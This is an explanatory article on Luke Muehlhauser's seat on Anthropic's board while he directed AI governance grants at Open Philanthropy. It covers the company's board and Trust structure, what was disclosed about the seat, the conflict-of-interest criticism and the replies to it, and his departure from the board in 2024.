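# Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board while at Open Philanthropy

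## The two roles and how the board seat worked

Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of work on the dangers of advanced AI. For part of that time, until May 2024, he also sat on the board of directors of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. He was therefore helping to oversee an AI company while helping to decide which researchers and think tanks would get money to study how governments should oversee such companies.

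### Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy

Before he became a grantmaker, Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to prevent machines more capable than people from causing a catastrophe. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, according to its staff biography, and worked as a research analyst and then a senior research analyst on subjects ranging from forecasting to animal consciousness. He later took charge of the grants on AI governance and policy, and by October 2023 he was a senior program officer.

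A program officer looks after one field for a funder, finding people and organisations worth supporting, judging what the money would achieve and writing the recommendation. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. An officer's power is mostly in choosing what to recommend, because a proposal that the officer passes over will rarely reach the people who could approve it.

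Open Philanthropy's grants in Muehlhauser's field were large by the standards of Washington think tanks. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) listed $55 million for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, technology specialists who work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico did not trace individual grants to Muehlhauser.

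### Anthropic and its ties to the funder

Anthropic was founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, are siblings who had worked at OpenAI. In May of that year Anthropic (2021) announced its first big round of investment, a $124 million Series A. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other named investors included Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Anthropic listed Moskovitz, not Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy's main donor owned part of Anthropic whether or not Open Philanthropy itself ever held a share. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go "back into our philanthropic work".

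Open Philanthropy also had a family tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and in 2023 its director of AI strategy, is married to Daniela Amodei and was once Dario Amodei's roommate. Apart from anything Muehlhauser did on the board, he worked at an organisation whose principal donor had invested in Anthropic and whose former head was married to one of Anthropic's leaders.

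### What a director does and owes

A company's board of directors chooses the chief executive, oversees the leadership and can replace it, while the managers hire the staff and run the business day to day. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward it. In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders enforce that duty. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains, only they can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock to align their interests more closely with the stockholders'.

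Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the stockholders' interests. Its charter gives that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 the company said that Delaware law permits its directors to weigh the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock-market listing, instead describes the company as "required to balance" stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and the public purpose, which matches the statute. Either way, Anthropic's directors have more room than most to favour a course that costs the company money. However, the legal form does not let members of the public hold the directors to the public purpose, which Anthropic gave as a reason for adding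 the Trust.

Someone in Muehlhauser's position can face two kinds of conflict. In a financial conflict of interest, money that a person stands to gain or lose could sway their judgement. Open Philanthropy's statement that he had no financial interest in Anthropic addresses this kind. A conflict of duty can arise without any financial stake, when one person owes loyalty to two organisations whose interests can diverge. For example, a director might hear at a board meeting that the company plans to release a powerful model in three months, and the next morning, as a grantmaker, open a proposal from a think tank that wants a law to delay such releases. He owes it to the company not to use what he heard, but he also owes it to the funder to judge the proposal as well as he can.

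The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means staying out of the affected decision. The director leaves the room for a vote, or the program officer hands a proposal to a colleague. Recusal works well for occasional conflicts, but less well when most of one job overlaps with the other.

### The board in October 2023

When Politico's article came out in October 2023, Anthropic had four directors. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* (2024) names them as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and Muehlhauser. The Amodeis ran the company and Razavi worked for an investor, so Muehlhauser was the only director who did neither.

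*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a board of five, with the Trust electing one director at first. The three helped draw up the new structure as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they knew the documents at first hand, though they were also explaining a client's design. In October 2023 the Trust had yet to elect its director, so the fifth seat was empty.

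### How the Trust was to gain seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It first appeared in the Series A papers of 2021 as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was to elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic then reworked the legal design. When it closed its Series C investment round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Trust can hold and which carry the power to elect and remove some of the directors. The amendment also created a board seat for Series C and later investors.

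According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust's power was to grow from one director out of five to two and then three, with each increase depending on the passage of time or on how much money the company had raised. The dates come from Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments on the site AI Lab Watch and obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. His post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) puts the second director in July 2024 and the third in November 2024. The first was due in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024, and Stein-Perlman could find no explanation for the delay.

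The November date comes from a formula in the charter, under which the last step would take effect on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came sooner. For a November 2024 date, the board would have made that determination in about March 2024, the month Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment. If so, Muehlhauser was still a member when the board made the determination that led to its loss of control to the Trust eight months later.

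Which chairs would change hands is a separate matter, and here the evidence is thinner. By November 2024 the charter left two seats to stockholders, one for holders of preferred stock (the kind that investors buy) and one for holders of voting common stock. In Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) and the discussion around it, he combined this with press reports and concluded that the Trust would add a fifth director and in time take over the seats of Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei. His reconstruction comes out like this:

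| Holder in October 2023 | Who would choose the director once the Trust had three seats |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Stockholders |
| Luke Muehlhauser | The Trust, from July 2024 |
| Daniela Amodei | The Trust, from November 2024 |
| Vacant | The Trust, originally from September 2023 |

The inference is good for Muehlhauser's row. Razavi fits the investors' seat, which leaves one stockholder seat for the other three sitting directors, and it would be odd for the founders to let both of their own seats go to the Trust while Muehlhauser kept his. The inference is weaker for Daniela Amodei's row. A later comment under Stein-Perlman's post repeats that her seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees left her in it, but the commenter could not recall a clean source. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) puts both Amodeis in seats that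 common stockholders elect. That post describes the board after it had grown to seven, so both accounts may be right for their dates.

Until the Trust had its majority, the sitting directors also had a good deal of influence over it. The board picked the first five trustees, after what Anthropic called a year-long search. One of them was Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, which had received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI and biosecurity work that same spring. It is not public whether Muehlhauser joined the board early enough to take part in the choice. Changing the Trust's powers in the charter requires a large stockholder vote and, by Stein-Perlman's reading, the votes of at least 75 percent of the board. One way to get the stockholder vote involves the holders of Series A stock, the round in which Moskovitz invested.

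### How Muehlhauser came to have the seat

Neither Anthropic nor Open Philanthropy appears to have announced Muehlhauser's appointment. He joined the board sometime between Anthropic's founding in 2021 and October 2023, when Politico reported that he was already a member. The Trust cannot have chosen him, since it elected its first director only in 2024. The stockholders, some class of them, or the other directors must have chosen him, since a Delaware board can usually fill its own vacancies.

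The only evidence that Open Philanthropy had a right to the seat is a remark by Stein-Perlman, who wrote after Muehlhauser's departure that his "weak impression" was that Open Philanthropy could fill the seat until the Trust took it over. He gave no source. If such a right existed, it was probably in a voting agreement, a contract in which stockholders promise to elect one another's nominees. Anthropic has a voting agreement, but it was still not public in early October 2026, when loops called for its release and guessed that the stock-market listing might make it public. Even its release might not settle the question, since an agreement rewritten by 2026 would not necessarily show who could name a director three years earlier.

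Muehlhauser's position looks different depending on how he got the seat. If Open Philanthropy had the right to appoint him, he was in practice its representative, and it could have replaced him when the overlap with his grantmaking became a problem. If the founders asked him to serve because they trusted his judgement on AI risk, he held the seat in a personal capacity and Open Philanthropy only allowed it. He owed Anthropic the same legal duty of loyalty in either case.

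In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in connection with the grant. He left in 2021, the year the Amodeis started Anthropic. This makes it more plausible that Open Philanthropy saw a board seat as a normal way to watch over a company it cared about, and perhaps that it sought one at Anthropic too. But the parallel is loose, because the OpenAI money was a grant, which Open Philanthropy's spokesperson described to Politico as support for safety work and "not an equity investment", while the known money in Anthropic was Moskovitz's own investment. Nothing on the public record links that investment to Muehlhauser's seat.

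## What was disclosed about the seat

The earliest known public statement about the seat is a footnote in Muehlhauser (2023), *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a post on Open Philanthropy's website dated April 17. Muehlhauser wrote that the opinions in the post were his own and not Open Philanthropy's. In the footnote to that sentence, he added that he was also a board member at Anthropic, that he had "no shares in the company" and was "not compensated by it", and that he was not speaking for Anthropic either. He marked one paragraph of the post as an April 18 addition but not the footnote, so the footnote was probably there from the first day.

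The footnote shows that he was already a director almost six months before Politico's article. Anthropic announced the first trustees in September 2023, after a year-long search. Unless the board chose them very early, he was a director for at least the last part of that search.

### Why readers of the twelve ideas needed to know

Muehlhauser wrote the post because many people had asked him for policy ideas after a run of advances in AI. He warned that none of the twelve ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any might do more harm than good. Four concern the most capable general-purpose models, which he called frontier models: controlling their export, requiring a licence to develop them, protecting them from theft, and testing them with the help of an independent auditor. Three concern computer chips: building security features into them, tracking them and licensing large clusters,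 and making it possible to shut clusters down quickly. Two would put public money into research on AI safety and on defensive information security. The last three are a narrow exemption from antitrust rules, mandatory reporting of incidents, and clearer liability for harm.

Anthropic was developing frontier models, so nearly all of this would affect its business, though it is often hard to say whether it would help or hurt. Applying for a licence would take time and paperwork, and the government could refuse to grant one. But a licensing requirement might also keep competitors out. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that the costs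 would fall on companies with vast resources, not on start-ups that build less dangerous systems.

Raji and Levine may both be right, but about different start-ups. If the rule covers only very large models, a small firm with a modest model would be exempt, but a firm trying to catch up with Anthropic would need a licence that Anthropic already had. Muehlhauser gave no threshold for the licence. For export controls he suggested, as an example, the computing power that $1 billion could buy in 2023, a threshold that would probably have exempted almost everyone at first.

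On information security, Muehlhauser wanted extra-strict protection against hackers, intruders and untrustworthy staff, starting while a model is still in training. This is expensive and slows research because fewer people can work with the model. When Anthropic explained the Trust, it contrasted "nation-state level security" with putting "being the first to market" above everything else. However, a legal requirement would also bind Anthropic's rivals. A company that already plans to pay for good security benefits if its competitors have to pay for it too, and a company that lets anyone download its models could hardly comply.

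Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a safe harbor lets them cooperate within defined limits without that legal risk. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back new models until both had run the same safety tests, a regulator might see two rivals limiting supply. Muehlhauser's exemption would make such an agreement legally safer. It is the easiest of the four ideas for an AI company to like, since no company would have to use it. The danger is mainly to customers, if companies use safety as an excuse to stop competing. He noted that lawmakers would need to define the exemption carefully.

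Clearer liability could be the most expensive of the four for Anthropic. Muehlhauser wanted developers to be liable for concrete harms, especially physical and financial ones, and he wanted the law to address models that carry out actions. A company selling such models would face more lawsuits and higher insurance bills, but it could still gain an advantage over careless rivals if courts were more lenient with developers who had taken precautions. He did not specify whether a developer would pay only when it was negligent or for any harm its model caused, and the cost to Anthropic would depend heavily on that.

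Muehlhauser also explained in a footnote why he had left some ideas off the list. One was a national research cloud, a public computing service for researchers. He guessed it would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI and let more people train dangerous models. Another was a law to stop AI companies from relying on copyright's "fair use" exception when they train language models. He thought some rules of this sort might be worth having to gain time, but he had not made them a priority. Both views fit his beliefs about the risks of AI, and both also suit a company that trains language models and would rather not have more competitors.

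He gave little of his reasoning, as he acknowledged, so readers had few arguments to check and had to rely more on what they knew of him. The post ended by inviting readers with skills, contacts or money that could help advance the ideas to fill in a form, which he and some of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy would see. Someone hoping to campaign for AI licences could therefore have sent their plans to a director of a company that would need a licence. The footnote was enough to warn anyone who opened it, but the main text mentioned only his job at Open Philanthropy.

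There is some evidence that he was not writing for Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, tweeted that June that he opposed licensing regimes because they look like "picking winners". In June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic, like many safety advocates, had so far concentrated on policies that keep options open, prepare for a fast reaction later or give the world better insight. Requiring a licence to develop frontier models goes well beyond such policies.

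### Money

In October 2023 Levine told Politico that Muehlhauser "holds no financial interest" in Anthropic. This goes slightly further than the footnote, since someone without shares or pay could still have a stake in a fund that had invested in the company. Both statements come from people with a reason to play down a conflict, but lying would have been risky because Anthropic's lawyers and executives knew who owned its stock and whom it paid. No contrary evidence has come out either. It is reasonable to accept that in 2023 he did not stand to gain personally if Anthropic's value rose. Neither statement covers Moskovitz's stake in the company.

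Karnofsky had much more to disclose. In a 2023 post, he wrote about his marriage to Daniela Amodei, at first assuming readers would guess that she owned a significant amount of Anthropic stock. He then edited the post to say so and to mention her OpenAI equity. She had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic equity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He declined to give the amounts. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders now say they will give away the same share.

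Karnofsky also said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning his wife's position if he was not sure people knew about it. He was then exploring work on safety standards for AI companies, and he wrote that the conflict might force him to stick to advising, with no formal powers, or to leave the field altogether. When he left Open Philanthropy in 2024, he wrote that it would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had since hired him.

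Muehlhauser's household had no fortune comparable to Karnofsky's, so a shorter statement about money was reasonable. But as a director, Muehlhauser owed Anthropic a legal duty that Karnofsky, a director's husband, did not, and he appears to have published nothing about what that duty kept him from doing at Open Philanthropy.

### Where the seat was and was not listed

Muehlhauser's staff page on Open Philanthropy's website did not mention Anthropic. It covered only his research, his grantmaking and his previous job, and it had the same text on May 2, 2024, while he was still on Anthropic's board. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* page, does not mention the seat either.

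Open Philanthropy used to include its staff's relationships with grantees in its public write-ups of grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped doing so in August 2017 and took down most of the old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Grant investigators, the staff who assess proposals, have to disclose potentially relevant relationships internally before anyone approves a grant. A 2023 grant page that doesn't mention Anthropic is therefore not evidence that Muehlhauser hid the seat from his colleagues, but outsiders also can't use it to confirm that he disclosed the seat to them.

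Anthropic was no more forthcoming. When it introduced the Trust in September 2023, it named the five trustees and several of the outside lawyers who had helped design it, but not the directors who had picked the trustees. In May 2024 Stein-Perlman complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not said who was then on its board. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced that Jay Kreps was joining the board and Muehlhauser was stepping down. That appears to be the first time the company publicly named Muehlhauser as a director.

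Anthropic started listing its directors and trustees on a standing page only after this. Stein-Perlman welcomed the change in a comment under his post, because a company is more likely to update such a page than a dated announcement. The list he saw included Kreps but not Muehlhauser, whose name probably never appeared there. The 2026 version of the page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, still lists both directors and trustees.

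### What Open Philanthropy's conflict policy covered

Open Philanthropy published an undated summary of its internal conflict-of-interest policy. It revised the policy from time to time, so the summary may not exactly match the rules in force while Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board. The policy defined a conflict of interest as one between a person's "private interests" and their official responsibilities, and its stated concern was gain for staff, their families and others close to them. That covers money and friendship more clearly than the legal duties a director owes to a second organisation.

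Open Philanthropy required each grant investigator to list relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. It had to include relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and "any other interests where a conflict of interest may arise". Open Philanthropy's lawyers then decided which conflicts were serious and how to handle each one. The options ranged from telling the people approving the grant, to having an independent reviewer assess the proposal, to recusal. The choice depended partly on whether a suitable reviewer was available. That could have been awkward in Muehlhauser's case, because he led Open Philanthropy's work in the field and the colleagues who knew it best probably worked under him.

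An unpaid seat on an AI company's board would seem to belong on such a list for someone who funded work on regulating AI companies. But the only board seat among Open Philanthropy's examples was at a company that sold services to Open Philanthropy. That is an easier case because the conflict arises when someone signs a contract, while Muehlhauser's could arise in any grant that might affect what the law required of Anthropic.

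The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, has a passage on nonprofit boards that is much closer to his situation. Coefficient Giving warns that confidentiality and the "duty of loyalty" can conflict with a staff member's job. It generally discourages staff from joining such boards and suggests they act as observers or give detailed feedback instead. The passage does not discuss company boards, and nothing in the policy connects it to Muehlhauser.

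None of these documents or statements explains how he was chosen. Press coverage in the autumn of 2023 described him as the director representing the Series A shareholders, a group that included Moskovitz. Even if that is right, it doesn't show who proposed him or whether Open Philanthropy had any say.

It is also not public whether he ever recused himself. The hard cases would have been proposals to Open Philanthropy from groups working for or against rules on frontier models, and Anthropic board discussions of the company's position on those rules. He may have stepped aside many times, or the lawyers may have decided that telling his manager was enough.

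How confidential information was handled is just as unclear. Open Philanthropy barred its staff from trading on "material nonpublic information", meaning facts that would move a company's share price if they became public. That rule would have stopped Muehlhauser from buying stock after an Anthropic board meeting, but it did not cover what he should do if something he heard there changed his opinion of a grant proposal.

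## The conflict-of-interest criticism and the replies

On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI law. Bordelon mentioned Muehlhauser's board seat in one sentence, in a passage on the funder's ties to AI companies, and included the reply that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic in another. None of the critics Bordelon quoted mentioned Muehlhauser.

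### The criticism of the network

Much of the article concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the Horizon fellowships. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. By October 2023, Horizon had fellows with all three senators whom Bordelon described as the majority leader's top lieutenants on AI legislation. Another fellow went straight from a job at OpenAI to working for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing with Senator Josh Hawley that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI.

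Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. He said the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write AI laws, which he called a conflict of interest. That description is accurate only if Open Philanthropy counts as part of the AI industry, so its ties to Anthropic and OpenAI mattered a great deal to the story. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

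Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, were more worried that the network's talk of human extinction would draw Congress's attention away from problems that AI systems already cause, such as bias and misinformation. This objection does not depend on any ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. However, Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates did not need any particular worldview.

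Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later put Good Ventures' donations to Horizon at $11.8 million for 2023 alone. It also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split is a fair answer to suspicions of party bias, but it does not rule out bias toward a company, which can have allies in both parties.

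Coverage soon stopped mentioning the seat. Four days after the investigation, Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) presented the fellowships as a covert influence operation and did not mention Muehlhauser.

### The argument about the seat

Nobody in the article spelled out the case against the seat itself, but it would run roughly like this:

1. Muehlhauser steered grants that shape AI policy.
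2. AI policy affects Anthropic's business.
3. As a director, Muehlhauser owed duties to Anthropic.
4. His grants could therefore favour Anthropic, or look as if they did.

It is hard to show how far the grants shaped policy. RAND told Politico that it had strict rules to stop funders from influencing its analysis, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it had complete discretion over its recommendations. Muehlhauser wrote around the end of 2024 that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies, and that their grantees sometimes pushed for nearly opposite policies. But a funder can shape policy even if it dictates no positions, because its grants help determine who can afford to work on policy full-time.

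On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. Muehlhauser had published his twelve policy ideas, including a licence, two days earlier, and RAND received its $5.5 million AI grant that month. Alstott wrote that he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff, so he had probably started well before Muehlhauser's post. Although the timing looks like coordination, it is more likely that Open Philanthropy gave money to an institute whose people already agreed with it, and that the money helped them be heard.

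AI policy clearly affects Anthropic, and even Levine's defence was that the new rules would cost it money. Muehlhauser also clearly owed the company a duty of loyalty, but that duty was too narrow to support the argument. A director may not use the company's secrets against it or exploit his position at its expense, but he does not generally have to promote its interests in his other job. Anthropic's directors also have to weigh its public purpose, and Muehlhauser could have believed that a strict law served that purpose even if it cost Anthropic sales. The conflict of duty would have been sharpest if the best grant he was considering was meant to hurt Anthropic, such as one for a campaign to stop it from training its next model.

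Personal gain is the weakest ground for suspicion, since Muehlhauser had neither shares nor pay. Levine went further and called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees had financial motives. That may well be true, but a conflict of interest depends on a person's position, and people with good motives can have one. A judge, for example, has to step aside from a case in which her brother is the defendant, even if she would be fair.

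Moskovitz's pledge to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy is similarly limited. He would not get richer, but his foundation would have more to give away, and Muehlhauser's grant budget might have grown with it. Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to charity, to address the safety and security of powerful AI. Someone who believes that investing in Anthropic serves this purpose could favour the company in good faith, and a rule about financial interests would not cover that.

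Confidential information is a more serious problem because it can arise even if Muehlhauser had no wish to favour anyone. Suppose a research group asked him for money to compare the security of the leading AI companies, and he had just heard at a board meeting that Anthropic had failed an audit. He could not tell the group, and even if he tried to set the information aside, he would still know that funding the proposal might embarrass the company. The group would also have to explain its plans to an Anthropic director to get the money. Some applicants might leave Anthropic out of their proposals to be safe, without him ever finding out.

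The remaining issue is the appearance of a conflict. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had a conflict-of-interest policy that covered perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, so the seat probably needed managing from the day Muehlhauser took it. RAND's spokesperson told Politico that Matheny's place on Anthropic's Trust had been reviewed for potential conflicts. Levine, at least as Bordelon reported it, said only that Muehlhauser had no financial interest.

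The argument therefore shows that Muehlhauser could have favoured Anthropic and that outsiders had reason to wonder, but not that he actually did so. None of the critics in Bordelon's reporting pointed to a grant Muehlhauser had made or refused for the company's sake.

### Would licensing help Anthropic?

Levine argued that licensing would burden the leading AI companies, while Raji argued that it would protect them. Venkatasubramanian agreed with Raji, and said that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage.

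How much a cost hurts a company depends on what its competitors can afford. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in staff time, testing and delay. Anthropic could have paid that fairly easily, since Amazon was then expected to invest up to $4 billion in it. A new company that had raised $100 million to train its first large model would spend a fifth of its money on the licence before it began. The exempt start-ups that Levine had in mind would not be competing with Anthropic at the frontier, so the critics have the better argument on the narrow question of entrenchment.

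The companies' own behaviour is mixed evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to require licences, and he is unlikely to have done so if he expected them to ruin his company. Perhaps he thought they were worth the burden, or expected regulation anyway and wanted a say in it. However, Jack Clark's tweet complaining about "picking winners" is close to Raji's objection. The tweet is only one founder's view, and Anthropic's spokespeople would not comment on the record about the company's policy goals.

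### The complaint from advocates of a pause

Other critics complained that Open Philanthropy was too gentle with AI companies. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most capable AI. She came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort. Open Philanthropy drew many of its ideas and staff from the same movement. In August 2023, two months before Politico's article, Elmore argued that the movement's funders avoided public campaigns for a pause because these could reduce their influence with the companies.

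She later made a harsher version of the criticism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes her accusing Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The article also discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

A funder that doesn't care whether Anthropic succeeds might still turn down protest groups, because it wants to stay on good terms with the company in order to make it safer. A board seat is about as much influence as an outsider can get. If Muehlhauser had recommended money for a public campaign to stop Anthropic's work, his fellow directors could fairly have questioned his loyalty to the company. Elmore's complaint therefore applies to the board seat better than most of what Politico's critics said, although she aimed it at Open Philanthropy as a whole.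 Other advocates of restricting AI have made the milder complaint that people in Open Philanthropy's network preferred working with the companies to helping a worried public restrain them.

Elmore is the only source for her account of the 2023 refusal. She has called Open Philanthropy's reasons nonsensical and dishonest, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published them. Muehlhauser wrote in general terms that funders turn down the vast majority of proposals and that most of the guesses he had heard about Open Philanthropy's refusals were wrong. In another post he encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly, but he credited most concrete progress to people who had worked for years behind the scenes. Someone who believed this might turn down a protest group for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

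Jaan Tallinn's case is a useful comparison. He led Anthropic's Series A, so he had a direct stake in the company, yet Elmore names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his money, among PauseAI's funders. Tallinn reportedly leaves the choice of grants to others because of his investments in AI companies. This suggests that money from someone with ties to Anthropic can reach the company's opponents if other people choose the grants.

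Open Philanthropy did support some public warnings about AI. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which in May 2023 organised a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. An Open Philanthropy employee said staff there helped find signatories. But senior people at the leading AI companies also signed the statement, so it put little pressure on those companies.

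### Muehlhauser's list

Around the end of 2024, about seven months after leaving Anthropic's board, Muehlhauser responded to the accusation that Open Philanthropy protected AI companies. He wrote that the frontier companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their safety and security precautions were inadequate. He made no exception for Anthropic. He also wrote that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies in official communications, but that such criticism was too rare.

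Some readers doubted it, so he posted about thirty links that a colleague had collected. Most were tweets by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. He also pointed to a report card on AI companies' safety that several grantees had helped grade, and to an open letter, signed by several grantees, that asked AI companies to let employees speak about risks without retaliation.

A reader asked whether two people on the list had received money from Open Philanthropy: Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect section, and Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center. Muehlhauser checked with his colleague and withdrew the names of Piper and another Future Perfect writer, Sigal Samuel, because Open Philanthropy had never funded the section. He kept Neyman on the list because Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and was willing to do so again. The reader accepted this but recalled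 a period when the center had avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest.

The corrections don't affect most of the list. Muehlhauser called it a "convenience sample", and it is enough to show that some of Open Philanthropy's grantees have criticised AI companies. It is weaker evidence about his time as a director, because all but two of the tweets date from mid-May 2024 or later, and he left the board that month.

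One critic of Open Philanthropy argued that it had little left to lose with OpenAI after the fight over Altman's firing in November 2023, and so no longer minded attacks on that company. Criticism of Anthropic would be a better test. The list includes some, such as an essay by the researcher Stephen Casper on Anthropic's attempts to understand the inner workings of its models. But criticizing a company's research is much milder than campaigning to stop it from training models, which Elmore wanted money to do.

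### The same charge after he left the board

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz took up the criticism of the network and wrote to four agencies to ask about AI staff paid by outside sources, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. He cited Politico's investigation and named Moskovitz in his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". He did not mention Muehlhauser or Anthropic in the letter, so he did not explain how a philanthropist's money would give a company influence.

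The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) tried to make that link through Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan. Both had worked at Georgetown's center, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, before joining the Biden White House. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Anthropic's support for export controls in 2025 is poor evidence of why officials had introduced them years earlier. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them.

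Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025. The Washington Examiner reported he did this to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer went further than his 2023 pledge, which covered only the returns. But as long as the charity holds the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

Newer versions of the criticism are mostly about future donations. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, many of its employees also plan to donate, and Coefficient Giving now seeks donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Transformer raised the concern that nonprofits meant to check on Anthropic could come to depend on its shareholders. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, already refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

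In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied, adding that it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to become one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. If that happens, recusal will be much harder than it was in Muehlhauser's case. He could have passed a difficult proposal to a colleague who did not sit on Anthropic's board, but now every colleague would be working for an organisation that relied on Anthropic's wealth.

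## The departure, the reasons given and what became of the seat

Muehlhauser ended his own conflict by leaving Anthropic's board in May 2024. On May 27, Stein-Perlman published his post suggesting that the Trust might be powerless and asking Anthropic whether the trustees had elected any directors. Later that month, Anthropic announced that the trustees had chosen Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent. "Separately", the company added, Muehlhauser was stepping down "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". Daniela Amodei thanked him for helping Anthropic through its "first phase of growth" in line with its public mission.

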